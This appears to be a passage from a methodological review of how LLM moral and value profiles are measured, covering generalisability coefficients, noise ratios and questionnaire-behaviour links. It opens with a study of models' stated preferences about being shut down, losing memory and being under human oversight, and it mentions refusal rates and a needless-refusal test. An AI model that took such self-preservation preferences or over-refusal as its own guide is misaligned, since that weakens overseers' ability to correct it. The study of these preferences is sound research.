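The design that moral foundations research lacks does exist for another subject. In August 2026, Hung studied what models seem to prefer for themselves, using 15 outcomes such as being shut down, losing memory between conversations, doing repetitive work and being under human oversight. Earlier studies of such preferences had reached conflicting conclusions, but they differed in their models, outcomes and instruments all at once. Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and varied only the instrument, using five:

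- a forced choice between two described outcomes
- a game in which the model collects points until a cost, graded in numbers, becomes too high
- the same game with the cost graded in words
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another
- a request to predict a choice the model is about to make

Eight models went through every combination of outcome and instrument five times: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 3.1 70B, Hermes 3 (built on the same Llama model), GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The analysis method needed a complete table of scores, so Hung excluded Claude, Hermes and Llama. Hermes often ran past the length limit. Claude refused 18 per cent of the questions and gave exactly zero as its answer to every trading question that could be scored. Llama appears to be missing only about five of its 375 scores, and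 Hung could have kept it in by using restricted maximum likelihood.

For the remaining five models, the variance divided as follows:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.188 |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.312 |
| Model by outcome | 0.028 |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.196 |
| Differences between repeats | 0.328 |

The top two rows are the same for every model, so they have no bearing on how models differ. The model-by-outcome variance is the part of a model's preferences that stays the same on every instrument, and corresponds to the profile effect MF in a moral study. The row below it is the part that changes with the instrument. Hung's main result is the share of the two that depends on the instrument:

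$$\frac{0.196}{0.196 + 0.028} \approx 0.876$$

So 87.6 per cent of the variance that distinguishes models depends on the instrument, leaving 12.4 per cent that does not. A study with one instrument therefore cannot reach a generalisability coefficient above 0.124, even with unlimited repeats.

A method like this can find an instrument effect where there is none, because noise also makes instruments disagree. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model answered all five instruments from a single set of preferences. The share that appeared to depend on the instrument averaged 0.278, exceeded 0.365 in 5% of simulations and never exceeded 0.442. The measured share was 0.876, far above that range.

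### From five instruments to 38

The generalisability coefficient for a model's preferences, with five instruments and five repeats, is

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{25}} = 0.348$$

Doubling the repeats to ten would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. To find how many instruments a coefficient of 0.80 requires, Hung kept five repeats and solved for the number of instruments, $k$. The error from one instrument is 0.1963 + 0.3279/5 = 0.2619. For G to be 0.80, the error has to be a quarter of the profile variance, which gives

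$$\frac{0.2619}{k} = \frac{0.0279}{4}, \qquad k \approx 37.5$$

or 38 instruments in practice. Hung counts four families of such instruments in the published literature.

The estimate of 38 instruments is very uncertain. A standard calculation from the published components, treating the effects as independent and normally distributed, gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.58 for the coefficient of 0.348. Reaching 0.80 would take 15 instruments at the upper end of that interval and several hundred at the lower end.

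Two of the five instruments, forced choice and predicting that choice, were also nearly the same. Averaged over models, their results correlated at 0.99, those of the two points games at 0.86, and those of forced choice and the numerical game at 0.01. The model-by-outcome variance is the average covariance across the ten pairs of instruments. If forced choice and prediction agreed completely about what is specific to each model, and no other pair agreed at all, that average would still be about 0.224/10 = 0.022, most of the measured 0.028. Preferences that hold across dissimilar instruments may therefore be even rarer than the figure of 12.4 per cent suggests.

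Hung also rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to the same spread. On 96 per cent of the trading questions, Gemini's answer was exactly zero, so rescaling made its few other answers look like a full set of preferences. But the main result doesn't depend on Gemini or the trading questions, since it stayed between 0.78 and 0.93 whichever single model or instrument Hung removed.

The coefficient for differences between models varied widely around this average, depending on the outcome. It was 0.894 for human oversight, which is high enough for most purposes, but zero for four other outcomes, including deletion of the model's weights and loss of memory. A moral profile could be just as uneven, for example if care scores were consistent across questionnaires but sanctity scores were not.

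Hung's study did not measure moral foundations. Its instruments are also less alike than the Questionnaire and the Vignettes, which both use numbered ratings, so the moral instruments may well agree better. The study's design is more useful for research on moral profiles than its results, which came from a short research sprint. The main data took 102 minutes to collect, and two planned instruments produced no usable scores.

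### A noise-to-signal ratio for value questions

Two instruments cannot agree about models if each of them mostly records noise. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, estimated the noise in one widely used set of ten value questions, which cover subjects such as abortion, religion, national pride and respect for authority. Their study, from August 2026, covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open models. For each model and question they calculated

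$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation over ten runs of one prompt, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over 30 prompts that tell the model to answer as a human being, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The denominator is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. Three of the 120 model-question pairs have no ratio because of refusals. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the other 117, which Nguyen and Ahmad take to mean that noise exceeds the differences between models.

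That count is probably too high for comparing models. The published formula adds the standard deviations of the two kinds of noise, but independent sources of noise add up as variances. If both kinds of noise are 0.6 and the spread between models is 1, the formula gives a ratio of noise to spread of 1.2, while adding variances gives $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.85$. Nguyen and Ahmad know this and defend their sum as a conservative upper limit on the noise, but a higher noise estimate makes the ratio more likely to exceed 1. Adding variances could reduce a published ratio of 1.3 to as little as 0.92.

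The ratio also includes prompt effects that all the models share. Nguyen and Ahmad place each model on a two-dimensional map of cultural values, and the combative tone moved the models an average of 0.51 units towards secular values. This average shift cancels out of comparisons between models when they all get the same prompt.

The ratio compares the noise in a single answer with the spread of averages over many answers. By the usual reliability formula, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a reliability of 0.50 for one answer, but 0.91 for an average over ten independently chosen wordings. A question with a ratio above 1 may therefore still be usable if answers are averaged over enough wordings, even though a single answer is unreliable.

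The ratio can also be too low, partly because the models' averages still contain some noise, which inflates their spread. With 30 prompts the effect is small, less than 2 per cent when the noise in one answer is as large as the true spread. Claude's variation between runs is zero by construction because Anthropic's service has no setting for the random seed, and Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that Claude's true ratios may be higher. A bigger problem than the noise in the averages is that the denominator comes from at most twelve models, since a standard deviation estimated from twelve values is typically off by about a fifth in either direction.

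The results by question are more informative than the total. Two of the ten questions resemble items about moral foundations. The median ratio was 0.42 for the one on respect for authority and 1.05 for the one on national pride, which is a form of loyalty. The median can also hide how much a single model's answers vary. It was only 0.57 for the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, largely because four models always gave the highest possible rating, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer under 25 of 29 other prompts.

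### Agreement for the wrong reason

Two questionnaires can also agree without measuring what their names suggest. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires written to measure different things, such as personality, values, empathy and well-being. A single component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance between models. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the largest component would have explained about 8 per cent.

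Models at one end of this component more readily endorsed statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and were less inclined to give socially desirable answers. To test this interpretation, the researchers also told the models to answer as a typical human. The items on which this instruction most reduced disagreement between models were largely those most strongly related to the component. People's ratings of the items also supported the interpretation, although six rated properties together explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences in how strongly items were related to the component. Closely related models can also score very differently on it. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all.

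The 47.1 per cent figure does not apply to conventional questionnaire scores. Plisiecki and colleagues summarised each questionnaire with one weighted score that emphasised the items on which models' differences were correlated, which increases the influence of any general habit of answering. A single score also can't show whether a model's profile across moral foundations would be the same on different questionnaires.

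A correlation between two moral instruments would not be enough to show that they measure the same moral concerns. If some models give the approved answer more readily than others, those models would score higher on care in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and also rate cruelty more harshly in the Moral Foundations Vignettes. A stricter test is whether loyalty scores on one instrument correlate more strongly with loyalty scores on the other than with care scores on the other. Psychologists call agreement between measures of the same thing convergent validity, and separation between measures of different things discriminant validity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies a looser version of the convergent test, relating scores for theoretically connected concepts across questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality.

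### How little six models can establish

Collecting many answers doesn't make up for having few models and instruments. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) collected 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on four safety tests, covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and needless refusals. The models answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work into several steps). Even with this many evaluations, the generalisability coefficient for an overall safety score was 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

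That interval includes both a score that gives no information about the models and one that ranks them very reliably. A textbook calculation for six models on four tests gives almost the same interval, from 0 to 0.88, so the width seems to come from the small number of models and tests. Even with 21 models on the same four tests, an estimate of 0.251 would have an interval from 0 to about 0.66.

In the same study, models' safety scores on otherwise identical questions differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether they picked from listed options or answered freely. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, which may explain part of the gap. The effect of a scaffold also varied between models. With a scaffold that splits a question into parts, Claude Opus 4.6 flattered the user more often, by 16.8 points, while Llama 4 did so less often, by 18.8 points.

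### What carries over to moral profiles

No published study appears to have used several instruments to separate the variance in moral foundation scores due to the model from the variance due to the instrument. Neither Hung's 87.6 per cent nor the figure of 38 instruments can be applied here, because both depend on the particular outcomes, instruments and five models studied. A moral foundation profile from one instrument may likewise be highly repeatable and still mostly absent from another, and only a study with several instruments can rule this out.

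Existing results give some reason to suspect that the choice of questionnaire affects a model's profile. Kirgis found a liberal pattern with the Vignettes. The profiles closer to those of conservatives, DaVinci2's and the pooled one from Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, came from the Questionnaire and from similar agree-or-disagree statements.

A tendency to agree could produce this contrast. A model that agrees with nearly everything gets similar scores on all five foundations, much as conservatives do, so it would look conservative on the Questionnaire even if it valued loyalty and sanctity no more than other models do. But these studies also used different models, prompts and human samples, so the instrument is only one possible cause. Giving both instruments to the same models would help isolate the instrument's effect. Researchers could also test for a tendency to agree by adding reversed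 statements, such as "Loyalty to one's group matters little", because a model that simply agrees with them would lower its loyalty score.

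## Whether a moral profile predicts how a model behaves

People mostly ask models for things like advice about a colleague or a draft of a reference letter, and rarely for moral ratings. For those uses, a low loyalty score matters only if the model also gives loyalty less weight when the prompt contains no rating scale.

### Seventeen models and three questionnaires

Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested this in October 2025, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a test of sexism and a test of racism. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 open models, mostly from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered every item five times, each with a different random seed.

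To measure reliability, the researchers rephrased the items, reversed the order of the answer options, and changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". The table gives the percentage of Questionnaire answers that stayed exactly the same after each change. The averages in the last row come from the published figures for the individual models.

| Model | Rephrased items | Reversed options | Changed punctuation |
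|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 62 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56 | 59 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | 71 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 40 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56 | 47 | 97 |
| Average of all 17 | 63 | 58 | 88 |

For comparison, the researchers recruited 150 Americans, kept the 144 who passed the attention checks, and had them answer both the original and rephrased items. On the Questionnaire, no model was inconsistent enough to count as an outlier among these people. That is a lenient standard, and some of the rephrasing changed the meaning. For example, "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became "For a good society, justice is essential", which is much easier to agree with.

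The fair baseline for judging how consistently models answer when the options are reversed is how often two runs of the unchanged prompt agree. Jung and colleagues instead compare the results with perfect agreement and conclude that models struggle badly. The nearest published substitute for the fair baseline is the punctuation change, and using it changes the conclusion for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 67 per cent of its answers when only the punctuation changed and 62 per cent when the options were reversed, so most of its inconsistency probably comes from random sampling. Qwen 2.5 72B kept 97 per cent and 47 per cent respectively, so reversing the options must have changed about half of its answers.

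Exact agreement is also stricter than a profile requires, since small shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

### Correlations between the tests

If the tests measure the same things in models as in people, some of their scores should be correlated in the same way. In people, sexism correlates positively with racism, respect for authority correlates positively with benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection), and concern for fairness correlates negatively with hostile sexism. Across the 17 models, these three correlations had the same signs as in people, at 0.47, 0.43 and −0.37.

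Jung and colleagues take this as confirmation that the tests relate to each other as theory predicts, but the confirmation is weak. None of the three rank correlations reaches about 0.48, the level needed for significance in the usual two-sided test with 17 models. The first two would pass a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers predicted the directions. All three correlations could also arise because some models have a stronger tendency than others to give approved answers.

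### Advice on 227 dilemmas

In the behavioural test for morality, each model gave advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, some from an existing collection and some that GPT-4o had condensed from Reddit posts. GPT-4o then judged whether the advice supported the action that fitted the relevant moral foundation. Its judgements matched those of two of the researchers on 88 of 100 answers. Centaur, a Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments, didn't follow the instructions well enough to be included, which left 16 models.

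For all five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), the rank correlation between models' Questionnaire scores and their advice scores was negative or weakly positive. For example, a model that scored high on loyalty was not reliably more likely to give loyal advice. The researchers conclude that the test scores do not reflect how models behave.

The published advice scores suggest one reason for these results. They give the percentage of dilemmas in which a model's advice supported the foundation:

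| Foundation | Dilemmas | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 56 | 44 | 64 |
| Fairness | 43 | 65 | 59 | 71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 37 | 32 | 46 |
| Authority | 60 | 28 | 23 | 34 |
| Sanctity | 44 | 51 | 39 | 57 |

The models gave similar advice. On every foundation, the standard deviation between models corresponds to about two dilemmas. A questionnaire can hardly predict differences that small, particularly since a different set of dilemmas, or a few errors by GPT-4o, could change the models' ranking.

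The models also answered questionnaires on sexism and racism, wrote reference letters for men and women, and recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users. Some correlations between questionnaire scores and bias in the tasks were strongly negative, so the models with the least prejudiced answers tended to show the most bias. In the housing task, larger models within a family tended to steer white users to better-off neighbourhoods more strongly, although they scored lower on racism. Part of this may be due to ability. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, showed almost no bias, but it may have too little information about Chicago's neighbourhoods to steer anyone. Larger models can probably identify both the answers people approve of and the richer neighbourhoods. Even so, the questionnaire would have been a poor way to choose the least biased model.

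### How much one advice task can show

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one task for each test. Giving advice is a small part of what a model does, and a broad trait might show up only when behaviour is averaged over many kinds of task. Psychologists who study people have the same problem, because a single act depends on the situation as well as on the person's traits.

Judging by the published examples, the advice task may not measure the same concerns as the Questionnaire. In one loyalty dilemma, a colleague's poor work is hurting the team, and the user asks whether to tell the manager. Reporting the colleague counts as the loyal choice, presumably out of loyalty to the team. A model that advises protecting the colleague loses a point, although many people would call that loyal too. In a care dilemma, a much-loved dog has seriously injured a child, and advice to put the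 dog down counts as caring. But one of the Questionnaire's care items is "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal". A model that strongly agreed with that item and therefore advised against putting the dog down would score higher on care in the Questionnaire but lower in the advice task.

The study is also limited by its small number of models. Even with 16 independent models, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95 per cent interval of about −0.5 to 0.5. These models are not independent, because they come from only four developers (Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba). The study is therefore good evidence that these scores don't predict advice closely, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship.

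It also lacks a human baseline for the behavioural test. The 144 people answered questionnaires but gave no advice on the dilemmas, so nobody knows whether the Questionnaire would have predicted their advice any better than it predicted the models' advice.

### The probability of replies that express a value

Another way to measure behaviour is to check which replies a model is likely to write. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did this for personality traits and for the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and benevolence. The study tested eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families.

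They used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five prepared replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had also completed value and personality questionnaires. If people who valued security tended to identify with a reply, the reply counted as expressing security. Song and colleagues then calculated the probability that each model would write each reply. A model's score for a value $v$ is

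$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{s \in S_v}\frac{1}{|R_{v,s}|}\sum_{r \in R_{v,s}} \log P(r \mid s)$$

Here $S_v$ is the set of requests with at least one reply expressing that value, $R_{v,s}$ is the set of such replies to request $s$, and $P(r \mid s)$ is the probability of reply $r$ given that request. The formula averages within each request first, so a request with several matching replies doesn't count more than the others.

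For each model, the researchers ranked the values by this score and compared the ranking with the one from a questionnaire. They did the same for the traits. The average rank correlations over the eight models were:

| Comparison | Ten values | Five personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire with short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies with long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies with short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

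The first row overstates the contrast because each short questionnaire takes most of its items from the long one. The correlations behind the averages also vary widely between models. For values on the long questionnaire, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

Long replies are less probable than short ones because they contain more words, so if the replies expressing tradition happened to be long, every model would appear to reject tradition. The researchers repeated the analysis with the average probability per token, and the gap between the first row and the others remained. Other features of the replies could have a similar effect. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower by replies than by the long questionnaire, possibly because of how those replies were written.

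Song and colleagues also found that people identified more with these replies when the replies matched their own questionnaire scores, so the replies and the questionnaires have something in common. However, rating how well a reply matches one's own thinking is still self-report, so the comparison was easier for people than for the models.

The study's explanation for the gap is that it is obvious what questionnaire items measure, so a model can recognise that two items are both about tradition and answer them alike. When the researchers disguised the items, answers to items about the same value became less consistent. They also report that telling models to answer as members of particular demographic groups shifted questionnaire answers much as real groups differ, but the probabilities of the replies did not shift correspondingly. Role-play on a questionnaire therefore seems to be poor evidence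 of how the same role would affect ordinary replies.

### Ten models that make the same choices

Song's method needs access to probabilities, which excludes most commercial models. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (January 2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues gave models a choice of actions, which let them test ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3. Their study also concerns Schwartz's values rather than moral foundations.

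The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write an action expressing each of the ten values. They arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each. They measured a model's chosen values by how often it picked the action for each value, and its stated values with a 40-item questionnaire. Across the ten values, the stated and chosen profiles correlated at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for the 47 Americans who completed both parts with enough attention.

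Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, and it is evidently not unique to models. The two correlations are too imprecise to rank because each covers only ten values. A standard confidence interval around 0.32 would run from about −0.4 to 0.8. Misunderstanding the values probably doesn't cause the gap, since four of the models picked the option that expressed a given value 88.7 per cent of the time.

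The profiles were very stable. Each model's questionnaire scores in English and Chinese correlated at 0.954 or more, and temperature had no significant effect on the choices of the four models tested. Rewording the prompt changed questionnaire scores by 9.3 per cent on average and choice frequencies by 2.5 per cent.

The models were also nearly identical to each other in how often they chose each value. Every pair correlated at 0.99 or above, whether the developers were American or Chinese, while correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The researchers conclude that training has made models' values converge, but the comparison with people is unfair because most of the models answered all 15,000 questions, while each person answered about 110. If a person would choose security 10 per cent of the time in the long run, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 3 percentage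 points, compared with about 0.2 for a model that answered every question. Much of the variation among people could therefore be sampling error. A fairer comparison would use 110 randomly chosen questions for each model.

Models may also agree partly because some options are better advice than others. In one question, a woman is upset that her former partner is introducing their three-year-old to his new girlfriend without consulting her. She can insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, focus on how much the child will enjoy the day, or remind him of family traditions. Most advisers would suggest the meeting, whatever they value most. If the actions representing some values are usually more sensible than those representing others, models that give sensible advice will end up with the same profile. The average human profile also correlated with the models'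 at 0.99, as we would expect if people were choosing the sensible options too.

Models with nearly identical averages can still disagree about particular cases, as models did about the Reddit quarrels described earlier. But there is very little variation between models in these averages for a questionnaire to predict.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most informative case because its questionnaire profile was distinctive and stable, yet it chose the same values as every other model in the choice task. Its average correlation with the other models on the questionnaire was 0.70, while all the other pairs were above 0.85. Its profile correlated at 0.954 or more between English and Chinese. This is only one model, and the choice task may be insensitive, but it shows that a distinctive, repeatable questionnaire profile can barely show in what a model recommends.

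### Moral concepts inside the model

Questionnaires and dilemmas measure a model's outputs. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (January 2026) instead looks for the foundations in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and then changes those activations. In a simple version of this approach, researchers subtract the average activations for neutral sentences from those for sentences about betrayal. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they add while the model is answering to see whether its answers change.

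If strengthening the loyalty direction makes a model condemn betrayal more severely, the direction has some causal role in the model's judgements. This would be better evidence that the model is using something like the concept of loyalty than a correlation would be. However, a model needs that concept to condemn a disloyal act, to excuse one, or to write a spy novel. Two models could represent loyalty in the same way and give it very different weight.

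Internal directions are therefore better evidence for shared moral concepts than for a moral profile specific to one model. To show that such a profile exists, researchers would have to find an internal quantity that differs between models when nobody intervenes, and show that it predicts which models give more weight to loyalty in new situations.

### Training that made a model more consistent

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind experiment from October 2026, found that training can make a model's answers more consistent without improving its moral judgement. This suggests that consistent answers are not a reliable sign of sound judgement.

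The researchers trained a small version of Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. They used software that checks logical constraints to confirm that, as encoded, no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model argued from five ethical theories in turn, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. It wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs, in both orders, to decide which argued better. Training rewarded the answers that won these comparisons. The researchers hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also judge well.

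The table compares the model before and after training on tests that it had not trained on.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options swap places (680 ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Evasive or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the framing of the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
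| Choosing the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became steadier and more direct. Its answers contained more words like "must" and "should" and fewer like "because" and "though". But it sided with the narrator about as often as before, and it accepted the assumptions in a user's question more readily. Its accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 points (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 4.8).

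The drop in flips could arise solely because the model gives its usual verdict more often. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict 92 per cent of the time, and the order of the options makes no difference. Two answers to the same question will disagree about 15 per cent of the time. If training raises that figure of 92 per cent to 97 per cent, they will disagree about 6 per cent of the time. The verdicts would be no better, and the model would give its bad ones more consistently too.

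The improvement also depended on the kind of task. When the trained model judged which of two human-written arguments was better, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

Four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced flips more than training did, bringing the original model's flip rate down to 2.1 per cent. They also reduced how often the model sided with the narrator, to 26.8 per cent. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of posts and called 32 of the 587 clear scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. A developer choosing by flip rate alone would have picked this version.

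The experiment never used consistency on MoralChoice as a reward, so it doesn't directly show what happens when developers train for it. It does show that the flip rate can halve while other measures of judgement stay the same or get worse, so the flip rate is a poor training target on its own. A generalisability coefficient is also a poor target on its own, because training that reduces random variation can raise the coefficient without making the profile more relevant to behaviour.

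The evidence comes from one small model, with a single training run for each version. Two variants, one using invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's reasoning, had similar gains in consistency but did not become less inclined to side with the narrator. The validity measures are also open to dispute, because choosing the moral of a fable tests reading as much as ethics, and the model scored its own answers for whether they accepted the user's framing. Scores from a larger Gemma model showed a change in the same direction but often differed on individual answers.

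### What better evidence of prediction would look like

A stronger test would start with behaviour that clearly involves one foundation. For loyalty, the researcher could ask each model to write two references for a former employee, based on histories that are identical except that in one the employee passed the company's plans to a competitor. The score would be how much less favourable that reference is than the other. Using the difference removes the effect of the model's general warmth, in the same way that subtracting overall severity from a profile removes the effect of general harshness. Other tasks could involve giving advice, summarising a dispute, or making decisions as an assistant inside a company. If loyalty is a broad trait, the models that react most strongly in one task should tend to do so in the others.

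The researcher would then check whether loyalty scores on the questionnaire predict loyalty in these tasks better than care scores do, and better than simple alternatives such as the model's size, its developer and its tendency to agree with statements. Size is an especially important comparison, given the results of the housing task.

Such a study needs many more models than anyone has used so far. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, it needs about 29 independent models. Measurement error raises the number. If the profile has a reliability of 0.66 and the behavioural score one of 0.75, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as

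$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.66 \times 0.75} \approx 0.35$$

and detecting it takes about 62 models. There may not be 62 models that are independent enough, since most come from a handful of developers.

A researcher could avoid this shortage by changing one model. They could train it to rate disloyal acts more harshly on one set of vignettes, train a copy on an unrelated task of the same length, and see whether only the first writes harsher reference letters. Steering the model with a sentence in the prompt is less convincing, because the sentence can affect the questionnaire and the letter separately, as may have happened with DaVinci2's charity donations. If the training changed the ratings but not the letters, it would have changed little beyond how the model fills in questionnaires.
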